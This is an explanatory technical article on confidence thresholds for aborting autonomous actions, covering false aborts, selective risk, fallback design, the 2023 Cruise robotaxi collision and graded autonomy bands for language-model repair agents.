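# Confidence Thresholds for Aborting Autonomous Actions: False Aborts and Low-Confidence Engagements

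## What an abort rule does and the two errors it trades

An abort rule stops an automated system, or keeps it from starting, when the system's confidence that it is about to act correctly falls below a set level. Engineers build such rules into robots, rockets, medical implants, weapons, machines that read printed characters, and software agents that run on language models. They do so for much the same reason in each case. A system that must always act will act even when it is most likely to be wrong, and some of those mistakes are expensive or impossible to undo. But a rule strict enough to prevent most mistakes will also stop the system on many occasions when it would have acted correctly.

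### The parts of the rule

An abort rule has four parts. The action is what the system will do if nothing stops it, such as landing or sending a payment. The confidence score is a number that should be higher when the action is more likely to be right. The threshold is the score below which the system aborts. The fallback is what the system does instead, such as hovering, returning to base or asking a person.

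*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) studies a robot controller that has all four parts. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) predicts an activity from sensor data and attaches a score to the prediction. The score measures uncertainty, so the robot carries out the matching action when the score is below the threshold and otherwise switches to a fallback. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the rule stricter. Published work uses both uncertainty and confidence scores, and the two are easy to confuse. From here on, a higher score means more confidence and a higher threshold means a stricter rule.

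The score can come from a program other than the one that picks the action. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates the predictor, which supplies an answer, from the rejector, which passes the answer on or blocks it. A rejector can screen inputs before the predictor sees them, check the predictor's output afterwards, or form part of the same model. Screening inputs is the simplest design and works with any predictor, but it can usually detect only that an input looks unlike the training data. The screen has no access to the predictor's uncertainty about a familiar but ambiguous case.

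### Right and wrong, acting and aborting

In any case, acting would be either right or wrong, and the system either acts or aborts. That gives four possible outcomes, two of which are errors.

| | Acting would be right | Acting would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System acts | Right action | Wrongful action |
| System aborts | False abort | Correct abort |

A wrongful action is an action the system took that turned out to be wrong. A false abort is an abort in a case where acting would have been right. False aborts are harder to notice, because a wrongful action tends to leave damage, whereas after an abort somebody has to find out separately whether the action would have gone well.

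Two ratios describe how a rule behaves overall. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system acts on its own. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases in which it acts. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give the standard formal versions. Let f be the predictor and let g(x) equal 1 when the system accepts input x and 0 when it rejects it. Let the loss ℓ equal 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then, with E standing for the average over all cases:

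- coverage = E[g(X)]
- selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

The denominator of selective risk includes only the actions the system took, so a system can score perfectly by acting very rarely. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, illustrate this with two rejectors. One blocks exactly the wrong answers, while the other blocks all the wrong answers and some right ones. Both are 100% accurate on the answers they let through, but only the second produces false aborts. Selective risk therefore means little unless coverage is reported with it.

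### When the check happens, and what happens by default

Some abort rules run once, before the action begins, and others keep running while it is under way. Running a rule during the action is harder because the score changes from moment to moment, breaking off is a manoeuvre with its own dangers, and at some commit point aborting becomes impossible or more dangerous than continuing. Most of the theory in this field, and the robot study by Gaus and colleagues, concerns the single check before acting.

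Systems also differ in whether they act or wait by default. A rocket in flight keeps flying unless its abort system detects signs of a failure. An implanted defibrillator waits until it detects a dangerous heart rhythm, then delivers a shock to correct it.

This difference makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. The rocket's detector checks for conditions that call for stopping, so a false positive is an alarm about a healthy rocket, which is a false abort. The defibrillator's detector checks for conditions that call for acting, so a false positive is a shock to a heart that did not need one, which is a wrongful action. Reducing false positives would therefore push the rocket towards more action and the defibrillator towards less. The terms "false abort" and "wrongful action" mean the same thing for both machines.

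### A delivery drone

Suppose a delivery drone makes 10,000 landing approaches. On each approach, its software produces a single score, the estimated probability that the landing site is clear. The operator later learns whether each site was clear, including those where the drone did not land, and finds that 300 were obstructed.

| Score | Approaches | Obstructed sites | Share obstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
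| 0.99 or more | 7,000 | 21 | 0.3% |
| 0.975 to 0.99 | 1,500 | 27 | 1.8% |
| 0.95 to 0.975 | 700 | 28 | 4.0% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 500 | 60 | 12.0% |
| Below 0.80 | 300 | 164 | 54.7% |

With the threshold at 0.99, the drone lands 7,000 times, including 21 times at obstructed sites. It aborts the other 3,000 approaches, of which 279 are to obstructed sites and 2,721 are false aborts. With the threshold at 0.95, it lands 9,200 times, with 76 wrongful landings and 576 false aborts. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

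| Threshold | Wrongful landings | False aborts | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always land) | 300 | 0 | 100% | 3.00% |
| 0.80 | 136 | 136 | 97% | 1.40% |
| 0.95 | 76 | 576 | 92% | 0.83% |
| 0.975 | 48 | 1,248 | 85% | 0.56% |
| 0.99 | 21 | 2,721 | 70% | 0.30% |

The example also shows why a low-confidence engagement differs from a wrongful action. A low-confidence engagement is an action taken while confidence was low, whether or not it proved right. In the military case, it is an attack on a target. Suppose the operator counts any score under 0.95 as low and sets the threshold at 0.80. The drone then makes 500 low-confidence landings, of which 440 go well and 60 are wrongful. The other 76 of the 136 wrongful landings happen at scores of 0.95 or above, so forbidding low-confidence landings would not prevent them. The number of low-confidence actions is therefore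 a poor measure of the number of wrongful ones, though an organisation may still have good reason to forbid low-confidence landings, since it cannot know in advance which of the 500 will go wrong.

### Why moving the threshold only trades one error for the other

Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 adds 2,200 landings, 2,145 at clear sites and 55 at obstructed ones. Each added landing at a clear site removes a false abort, while each one at an obstructed site is a wrongful landing, so false aborts fall by 2,145 and wrongful landings rise by 55. The operator has changed only the threshold, and the drone's score still ranks the sites in the same order.

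As the threshold rises, each extra abort prevents fewer wrongful landings, so eliminating the last few errors takes a disproportionate number of aborts. The 300 aborts at scores below 0.80 prevent 164 wrongful landings, more than one for every two aborts. The 1,500 aborts between 0.975 and 0.99 prevent 27, about one for every 56. The IBM engineer C. K. Chow proved in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970, reprinted in Ashok Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977) that, under the best possible rule, the number of errors prevented per extra rejection equals the error probability at which the rule starts to reject. If the drone's scores are true probabilities, an extra abort at 0.95 therefore prevents a wrongful landing about one time in twenty, and an extra abort at 0.99 about one time in a hundred.

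Condessa and colleagues define classification quality as the share of cases in which the system either acts rightly or aborts rightly. For the drone, it is 72.6% at a threshold of 0.99, 93.5% at 0.95 and 97.0% with no abort rule. The strict rule scores far worse than no rule because the measure gives a wasted approach the same weight as a collision. Whether that weighting is sensible depends on how bad each error is, which the error table doesn't show.

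The options in the table are usually plotted as a risk-coverage curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which deals with systems that check scientific claims, builds the curve by sweeping the threshold from 0 to 1, computing coverage and selective risk at each setting, and plotting the pairs. The drone's curve runs from 3.00% risk at full coverage down to 0.30% at 70% coverage. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area beneath it, where smaller is better, or by the risk at a fixed coverage such as 80% or 90%. The area is convenient for comparing scores, but an operator has to run the drone at one point on the curve, and two curves with equal areas can differ badly there. The error-reject curve, used in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), instead plots the error rate against the share of cases rejected. The denominator of that error rate matters, because Chow divided errors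 by all cases rather than only the accepted ones. The drone's 21 wrongful landings are 0.21% of approaches and 0.30% of landings.

On real data, aborting can reduce errors much less than it did in the drone example. On EGO4D, a set of first-person videos, the classifier that Gaus and colleagues tested was wrong 36.5% of the time when it acted on every prediction. Acting only on the most confident tenth cut the error rate to 19.9%, so a robot that aborted nine times in ten would still have been wrong on about one in five of the actions it took. In a simple navigation simulation built on the same classifier, the collision rate rose from 7.2% to 35.2% as they let the robot act more often. The simulation used an arbitrary formula to turn activity labels into left, right and straight-ahead moves, so these collision rates illustrate the trade-off but are weak evidence about any actual robot.

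### What a better score changes

A better score reduces both errors by ranking more of the obstructed sites below the clear ones. If an improved camera let the drone's software spot ten of the 21 obstructed sites that now score above 0.99, those ten would drop to the bottom of the ranking and ten clear sites would take their places. The drone would still land 7,000 times, but wrongful landings would fall from 21 to 11 and false aborts from 2,721 to 2,711.

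Preferring the new score doesn't require weighing costs. Condessa and colleagues identify three situations in which one rejector beats another for any cost of aborting between zero and the cost of a wrongful action. The better rejector either keeps more right answers while rejecting equally many cases, rejects more cases while keeping equally many right answers, or rejects fewer cases while letting through equally many wrong answers. The improved camera meets the first condition. The drone's thresholds of 0.99 and 0.95 on the old score meet none of the three, so choosing between those thresholds requires information about costs.

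Better ranking can reduce errors only so far at a fixed threshold. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira et al., 2026) compares its results with two extremes, random rejection and an "oracle" that rejects the worst errors first because it already knows them. If the drone chose its 7,000 landings at random, it would make about 210 wrongful landings and 2,910 false aborts. With the oracle's ranking, it would make no wrongful landings but still 2,700 false aborts, because it turns away from 3,000 sites and only 300 are obstructed. The drone's actual score already produces almost as few wrongful landings as the oracle. Its false aborts come almost entirely from the strict threshold, and a better score would reduce them mainly by making a looser threshold safe. At a looser threshold, the oracle's ranking would let the drone land 9,700 times without either error.

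Calibrating the scores is separate from improving how they rank cases. A score is calibrated if cases scored 90% turn out right about 90% of the time. Suppose the drone's maker squared every score. The scores would no longer be calibrated, but the sites would stay in the same order, and if the threshold were squared too, the drone would land at exactly the same places. Likewise, a correction that calibrates the scores but keeps their order leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. Switching to a different uncertainty formula may not help either. When Gaus and colleagues compared seven common uncertainty scores at matched coverage, the robot acted and held back in nearly the same cases under all of them.

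### From rejected characters to selective prediction

The idea began with machines that read print. In 1957 Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, described a system that could identify a character on a business document or reject it as ambiguous. Chow's 1970 paper stated what researchers still call Chow's rule, which is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, worked out how rejections change the mathematical bounds on a classifier's error.

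Chow's analysis assumed that the designer knows the true probabilities, which is seldom the case. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) recounts that in the 2000s statisticians developed the theory of learning a reject option from data. El-Yaniv and Wiener then gave the subject much of its vocabulary, including "selective classification" and the "risk-coverage trade-off". They asked what a learner can guarantee from a finite set of examples in the idealised case where some available classifier makes no errors. If the learner chooses among finitely many candidate classifiers, it can avoid all errors by rejecting every input on which the candidates that fit the data disagree, and it will reject fewer inputs as examples accumulate. With infinitely many candidates, it may have to reject everything to avoid errors, and for some input distributions this happens even with simple linear classifiers.

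Later researchers applied the approach to deep neural networks, and the broader name "selective prediction" now covers numerical forecasts as well as classification. In Chow's setting, a rejected character went to a rescan or a human inspector, and in most later work, as *The Confidence Gate Theorem* observes, abstaining means giving no answer. A drone ten metres above a garden, however, still has to do something when it abstains, and whatever it does carries its own risks.

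## Choosing what the system does when it aborts

Designers have to choose the fallback before they set the threshold, because an abort helps only if the fallback is safer than the doubtful action. The delivery drone made 1,500 approaches with scores between 0.975 and 0.99, 27 of them to obstructed sites. If the flight home almost never fails, turning back from all 1,500 avoids 27 bad landings but leaves many parcels undelivered. If the flight home ends in a crash one time in fifty, perhaps because the battery is low by then, the same 1,500 aborts cause about 30 crashes, and the drone would do better to land. The safe flight home therefore justifies a much stricter threshold, even though the camera and the scores are the same in both cases.

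### Five kinds of fallback

Holding means waiting in the present state until confidence recovers or a time limit runs out. It suits doubts that are likely to pass quickly, such as when a person walks across the landing site, in settings where waiting does little harm. Its effect depends on what the system holds fixed. A hovering drone holds its position and keeps correcting for the wind, while a controller that holds its last command keeps sending the same steering instruction as the vehicle and its surroundings move.

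Stopping in place is safe for a slow warehouse robot that people can walk around, but dangerous for a car in a motorway lane and impossible for a fixed-wing aircraft. However, it requires few working parts, so it is often the option left after a serious failure.

Returning takes the system back to a state that was safe before, such as the drone's base or a computer's earlier settings. A physical return needs energy, a clear route and working navigation, and the problem that caused the abort may also have affected any of these. Software can return only from steps it can undo. It can restore a configuration file, but it may not be able to recall a payment.

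A system can also continue with reduced permissions, for instance at lower speed or with a shorter list of actions. This works when the designers understand the fault well enough to know which actions are still safe. A delivery drone with a failing downward camera might still be allowed to fly home at altitude, but not to land at customers' homes.

Deferral passes the decision to a person or another system. A person may know more than the machine but takes time to answer, so the designers still have to decide what the machine does while it waits and if no answer comes. Waymo's robotaxis ran into this problem during a San Francisco power outage in December 2025, when requests for human confirmation piled up. US defence policy on autonomous weapons combines deferral with stopping by requiring a weapon that cannot keep to its set limits to end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

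A single machine may need several abort responses. A filing by the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) lists five "degraded states" for its cars, each with its own response. A car with a harmless fault kept working until the end of its shift. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it finished its trip under tighter limits and returned to the depot. If a fault threatened its ability to drive, it pulled over at the roadside. If it lost part of its main driving system, a backup slowed it gradually and steered it clear of places such as intersections. If it lost the whole main system, it braked quickly in its own lane. Stopping in a traffic lane is worse than stopping at the kerb, but a badly damaged car may be unable to reach the kerb.

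### The minimal risk condition

SAE International, the engineering society that defined the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that an automated vehicle's fallback should reach. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains it as basically where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued."

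The right stop depends on the road and the fault. According to *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser distance sensor) might halt immediately. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an earlier paper from an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, tries to match behaviours to road and vehicle conditions. It quotes SAE's definition, which requires only that the stop reduce the risk of a crash. "Minimal" is therefore relative to the options the car has left and doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

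A system that can drive can't necessarily fall back safely. *Dynamic driving task fallback*, Connected Automated Driving's entry in a European glossary, treats driving and fallback as distinct functions. A Level 3 system drives the car under limited conditions and relies on a person to take over when alerted. Even within those conditions, it may not be able to bring the car to a safe stop every time one is needed. Engineers therefore have to design and test the fallback separately, and ISO (2024) has a standard specifically for the fallback manoeuvre.

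In June 2026 the United Nations adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring performance on the road (UN News, 2026). Summaries of the drafts by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, use the term "mitigated risk condition", a more modest description of a stopped car. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft from April, identified a gap in the reporting rules. Manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach the condition when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users on the way.

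### The commit point

Every fallback has a moment after which it no longer works. In aviation, one such moment is when an aircraft reaches its take-off decision speed, called V1. Before each take-off, the crew works out V1 from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot can brake and stop on the remaining runway. Above V1, braking could run the aircraft off the end, but the remaining engine power is enough to climb away, so the crew continues the take-off. The main exception is an aircraft that seems unable to fly. V1 is the commit point for stopping, and beyond it the fallback is to take off, circle and land.

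V1 is the highest speed at which a crew can begin to reject a take-off and still stop on the runway. The crew sets it before the aircraft starts to roll, so nobody has to estimate a braking distance at 140 knots with an alarm sounding. It depends on how well the fallback works, not on how confident anyone is. A wet runway, for instance, lengthens the braking distance and usually lowers V1. At low speed, crews will reject a take-off for almost any fault, but as they approach V1 they will do so only for something serious, such as a fire or an engine failure, because hard braking from high speed is itself dangerous. An automated system with a commit point should likewise require less confidence to continue as aborting becomes more dangerous.

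### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A system can also choose the wrong fallback. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw the pedestrian into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and the Cruise filing includes a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis.

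The robotaxi accurately tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian until the first impact, but its planning software didn't account for a possible collision between them. Within a second of that impact, its tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent. The pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi made contact. Exponent calculated that this was also the commit point, the last moment at which a braking command could have prevented contact. The robotaxi began to brake 0.25 seconds before contact and struck the pedestrian at about 18.6 mph. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either.

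The car stopped 1.78 seconds after contact, having run over the pedestrian with its left front wheel. Its collision software wrongly registered a side impact because, just before contact, the lidar sensors had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, bent towards the neighbouring lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The software instead selected a milder response, an "outermost lane stop", which Cruise had designed to take the car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic.

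The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. The car moved off again almost at once, reached 7.7 mph and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. It stopped for good only because its left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault requiring an immediate stop in a degraded state. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after first contact. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

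Cruise said that the whole sequence, from the Nissan's impact to the dragging, caused serious injury, and in November 2023 it recalled and updated the software. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, when staying put would block traffic. But when the car has hit a person its sensors can no longer locate, pulling over is a new action that could itself be wrong, so it needs its own abort rule. A reasonable rule would keep the car where it is until somebody has looked underneath. Some cars would then block a lane after a harmless bump, which is a false abort of the pull-over, but blocking a lane does far less harm than dragging a pedestrian.

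### Freezing the last command or updating it

The Cruise case is a single failure of one fallback, so we can't tell from it how the same car would have done with another. In *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems*, Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues (2026) compared fallbacks on the same system, a drone that uses its camera to line up with a ground vehicle. A predictor estimates the relative heading from the position, size and shape of the vehicle in the image. An abort rule sends that prediction on as a command only if the vehicle fills at least about 2.6% of the image and the last few predictions vary by no more than about 0.26 degrees.

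When either test fails, the system holds, and the researchers tried two kinds of hold. The first freezes the last command and repeats it until the rule lets a new prediction through. The second blends in a little of each doubtful prediction:

new command = (1 − α) × previous command + α × current prediction

With α at 0.1, for example, the command moves a tenth of the way towards each new prediction. After a long hold, the system switches to a different blending factor. The two versions used the same predictor and the same two thresholds, and made all the same decisions to act or hold, so any difference in the commands came from the fallback.

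The researchers tested both versions on recordings from an indoor laboratory, where a motion-capture system supplied the true headings. They then added random errors to the vehicle's apparent size or position. The table gives average errors in degrees at the strongest level of each disturbance.

| Condition | Predictions acted on | Error when acting | All commands, frozen hold | All commands, blended hold | No abort rule |
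|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recording | 96.4% | 0.089 | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.094 |
| Errors in apparent size | 54.0% | 0.166 | 0.350 | 0.248 | 0.228 |
| Errors in apparent position | 1.6% | 0.440 | 3.215 | 0.496 | 0.748 |

The abort rule reduced selective risk, the usual measure of error among the cases acted on, in every condition. With strong errors in position, selective risk fell from 0.748 to 0.440 degrees. But the rule let through fewer than 2% of predictions, and the rest of the time the drone repeated an old command while the true heading changed. Across all commands, this frozen hold had an error of 3.215 degrees, more than four times the error with no abort rule. Blending cut the error to 0.496 degrees. Selective risk doesn't show how bad the frozen hold was because it leaves out everything the system does after an abort.

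Even with blending, the abort rule didn't always improve accuracy. The system was slightly more accurate without the rule on the clean recording and with errors in size, though with errors in size the rule made the commands much smoother. The large gain with errors in position is partly due to the test. The added errors were random and averaged zero, and blending several predictions tends to cancel such errors, but it would not cancel a steady bias, such as one from a camera knocked out of line. The researchers also used recordings, so a bad command never changed the camera's next view the way it would in flight.

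Freezing did little harm when holds were rare. On the clean recording, where the system held less than 4% of the time, the average error was only 0.008 degrees higher with a frozen hold than with no rule. Ahmari and colleagues also tried a looser rule that checked only the vehicle's size in the image. In all three conditions, this rule accepted at least 91% of predictions and, with a frozen hold, was slightly more accurate than no rule. The large errors came when the stricter rule kept an old command in force much of the time. Designers who tighten a threshold therefore need to check whether the fallback still works well enough when it is used more often.

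### Graded rules and barred actions

With a single threshold of 0.9, a system responds as differently to scores of 0.89 and 0.91 as it does to scores of 0.1 and 0.99. A graded rule uses several thresholds, and the response becomes more cautious as confidence falls. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (Cherifi, 2026) describes such a rule for language-model agents that repair faults in vehicle chargers. An agent diagnoses the fault, proposes a fix and receives a confidence score for that fix.

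| Confidence score | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | The agent carries out the fix and logs it |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | The agent carries out the fix and notifies an operator |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | The agent recommends the fix and waits up to four hours for approval |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | The agent passes the case to a person with full context |
| Below 0.50 | A human expert handles the case |

The bands make scoring errors near a boundary less serious. A fix that scores 0.84 when it should have scored 0.86 is only delayed until an operator approves it, and the operator starts from a finished diagnosis. The notification band also gives someone a chance to catch a bad fix soon after it happens. This helps most when the fix is reversible. Cherifi's agents save the charger's state before they start so that they can restore it if a step fails.

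There is little evidence for the particular cut-offs. Cherifi does give a way to fit one threshold to data, which is to find the lowest score where fixes scoring at least that high fail no more often than a chosen limit. This could set the boundary between acting and asking, but not the one between recommending and escalating, and Cherifi derives none of the four cut-offs this way. The paper reports an overall false-positive rate of 3.8% but no failure rate for each band. If the scores are accurate, fixes in the notification band fail 10% to 15% of the time, so an operator would want to know how much harm those failures do before letting the agent act in that band. The paper is also inconsistent about where autonomy ends. In its failure analysis people take over below 0.90, but the bands let the agent act from 0.85.

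All the results come from a controlled set of 18,000 labelled incidents, and Cherifi, who ran the evaluation, founded the company that develops the system. The agents resolved 78% of the incidents on their own. Half of the rest went to people because the agents' confidence was too low, which Cherifi counts as appropriate behaviour. Some of those cases may have been false aborts, but Cherifi doesn't report in how many of them the agent's proposed fix was right. With that number for each confidence band, and an estimate of what an operator's time costs, a charging company could begin to justify its own boundaries.

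Some actions are prohibited regardless of the confidence score. Cherifi bars the agents from anything that affects high-voltage contactors (the heavy switches that connect the power), grid protection relays, emergency stops, safety-related firmware, or certificates and login systems. A second group, which includes ending a charging session or changing the power level, always needs a person's confirmation. These rules cause some false aborts, since the agent would often have been right.

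One reason to use bars is that they still work when the confidence score is high but the decision is wrong, as can happen when faulty sensor readings feed both. Another is that test data can't easily show that a score is good enough for the most dangerous actions. To show with 95% confidence that an action fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a company would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure, which is more than Cherifi's whole test set.

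## Choosing the confidence score

Unless designers bar an action outright, the decision to take it depends on the confidence score. The scores that need the least computation use numbers that a classifier already produces. Others need extra models, repeated runs or a comparison with the training data.

### How engineers compute the main scores

A classifier first computes a raw number, z, for each possible class. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each number and dividing by the total:

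p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Three common scores come directly from these probabilities. The top probability is the largest of them, and the margin is the gap between the largest and the second largest. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how widely the probability spreads across the classes. High entropy means low confidence, so engineers negate it to use it as a confidence score.

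These scores can disagree. Suppose the delivery drone's software sorts whatever lies below it into five classes, such as clear ground, person and water, and produces these results at two sites:

| Site | Probabilities | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52, 0.48, 0, 0, 0 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 1.00 bits |
| B | 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.77 bits |

If the probabilities are accurate, the software's answer is wrong 48% of the time at sites like A and 40% of the time at sites like B. The top probability and the margin both rank B as safer, but entropy ranks A first because A has only two plausible answers. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, point out that the scores can disagree in this way whenever there are three or more classes. With only two classes,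 the three scores always rank cases in the same order. When all mistakes are equally bad, the ideal score is the probability that the chosen answer is right.

Another group of scores measures disagreement between predictions. Engineers can train an ensemble, which is several copies of a model with different random starting points, and check how much their predictions vary. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation, runs one network many times and randomly switches off some of its units on each pass.

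A distance score measures how far a new input is from known examples. A network converts each input into a list of numbers, with similar inputs getting similar lists, and the system calculates the distance between the new list and those of the known examples. Face recognition systems often work this way, matching a face to a registered person only if its list is close enough to one stored for that person. Other scores are possible with language models, including confidence expressed in words.

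### Good ranking with bad probabilities, and the reverse

Squaring every score, as the drone's maker did earlier, ruins calibration without changing the ranking. Switching scores can also change the ranking without ruining calibration. Suppose a system makes 1,000 predictions, 700 of which are right, and engineers try two scores on them.

| Score | Value given | Predictions | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
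| First | 0.99 | 500 | 90% |
| First | 0.95 | 500 | 50% |
| Second | 0.70 | 1,000 | 70% |

The first score is badly calibrated, since predictions scored 0.95 are right only half the time. But a threshold of 0.97 would still cut the error rate from 30% to 10% while keeping half the coverage. The second score is perfectly calibrated but useless for an abort rule, because any threshold makes the system act either every time or never.

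Ranking quality is enough if engineers choose the threshold by trying many values on labelled test cases, but they need calibration if they treat the scores as actual probabilities. An engineer who used the first score and required "at least 90% confidence" would let all 1,000 predictions through, including 300 errors. Calibration also matters when an operator reads the score as a percentage, when a system combines scores from different models, or when a company applies the same threshold to many different machines. Erlygin and colleagues treat ranking and calibration as separate goals. They first build a score that ranks errors well, then fit a correction that turns it into an error probability without changing the order.

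### How much the choice of score matters

Gaus and colleagues compared seven scores on three sets of activity recordings. Four of the scores came from a single softmax output: entropy, margin and two close variants of the top probability. Two were the entropy and the variance of predictions over 30 dropout passes, and the last was the entropy of a three-model ensemble.

The researchers first looked for the accuracy a classifier needs before its scores help predict its errors. They retrained the classifier on between 5% and 70% of the training data, three times for each amount, and measured the rank correlation between uncertainty and error. They counted a classifier as competent once this correlation was reliably above zero in all three runs and varied little between them.

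| Dataset | Activities | Test cases | Full accuracy | Accuracy needed for reliable ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTEA | 20 | 1,954 | 46% | about 33% |
| EGO4D | 7 | 1,875 | 63.5% | about 58% |
| iAssist | 8 | 6,514 | 96.5% | about 70% |

The three cut-offs differ too much for an engineer to apply any of them to a new task. Meeting a cut-off also may not be enough, since a correlation just above zero may be too weak to be useful. On GTEA, the full classifier was 13 points above its cut-off. Yet when the researchers removed half the frames from the recordings, the abort rule left the error rate at 56%, the same as with no rule.

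Their finding that the choice of score barely mattered applies only above these cut-offs. On EGO4D, all seven scores correlated with error at between 0.26 and 0.30. At matched coverage, each of the other six led to the same decision as entropy in about 98% of cases or more. Replacing entropy with margin changed the accuracy of the robot's actions by less than half a percent, whereas restricting the robot to its most confident tenth of predictions cut the error rate by nearly half.

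The navigation simulation showed the same pattern. When the robot acted in about 40% of cases, the four scores tested there led to nearly equal collision rates. Letting it act more often raised the collision rate almost fivefold and raised the average penalty, which combined collisions and fallbacks, from 1.52 to 3.73. Changing the fallback from waiting to driving straight ahead also increased collisions substantially. A team with a competent classifier should therefore probably work on the threshold and the fallback before trying a more elaborate score. But all seven scores came from the outputs of similar classifiers, so we can't tell from the study whether a score that used other information, such as distance from the training data, would have done better.

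One of the study's more impressive results is hard to interpret. With half the frames removed from EGO4D, the classifier's error rate was 38.8%, and an abort rule set for 80% coverage on undamaged recordings reportedly cut this to 11.5%. Coverage on the damaged recordings must have been lower than 80%, because at that level the error rate would still have been 23.5% even if every aborted case had been an error. An error rate of 11.5% requires coverage of 69% or less, and we can't judge the improvement without knowing the actual figure.

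### Noise in the case and ignorance in the model

A low score can have two causes. The case may be ambiguous, as when fog hides half the landing site (aleatoric uncertainty), or it may be clear but unlike anything in the training data (epistemic uncertainty). More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

A single probability doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from a poor view or from a lack of relevant training data. Suppose five models estimate the chance that a site is clear. At a foggy lawn, all five give 0.50. At a roof covered in solar panels, a kind of site absent from their training data, they give 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05. The average is 0.50 in both cases, and only the disagreement shows that the models lack relevant training for the roof. The source of the uncertainty affects the choice of fallback. Over the lawn, the drone might hold until the fog clears. Waiting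 over the roof wouldn't help, so the drone should refer the decision to a person or return home.

Softmax scores can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. Gaus and colleagues trained classifiers with a fifth of the activities left out, then measured how often a random recording of an unfamiliar activity had higher entropy than a random recording of a familiar one. Guessing would score 50%, and the results were 35% on EGO4D, 42% on GTEA and 49% on iAssist. On EGO4D, the average top probability was higher for the new activities (0.738) than for the familiar ones (0.663). Gaus and colleagues think this is because the new activities shared movements and surroundings with known ones, so the classifier assigned them to the nearest known activity with high confidence. When they instead left out the rarest activities, which were easier to tell apart, the result on EGO4D rose to 67%. An abort rule based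 on softmax scores therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, in addition to any defence against inputs crafted to score highly.

Distance scores address this problem more directly, but a blurred photograph of a registered person can end up far from every stored face, and the system then rejects the person as a stranger with apparent certainty. Erlygin and colleagues added a penalty for rejections based on poor-quality images. They also separately estimated the risks of accepting a stranger, rejecting a registered person and confusing two registered people, and tuned a weight for each. On one face test, their score ranked likely errors at 0.44 with equal weights and 0.83 with tuned ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The image-quality penalty contributed at most 0.01 on the face benchmarks, so nearly all the gain came from the weights.

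### When a stricter threshold makes things worse

Raising the threshold normally makes the remaining actions more accurate, but not always. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Ronald Doku works out exactly when it does. Suppose an engineer raises the threshold from a to b, and let w be the share of cases scoring at least a that also score at least b. Then

accuracy above a = w × (accuracy above b) + (1 − w) × (accuracy between a and b)

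Raising the threshold from a to b avoids lowering accuracy only if the system is no more accurate on cases between a and b than on those above b. If this holds for every pair of thresholds, a stricter rule never lowers accuracy. Doku calls a band that breaks the condition an "inversion zone". The theorem is simple, as Doku acknowledges, but it gives engineers an easy test. They can sort labelled cases into bands by score and look for inversions.

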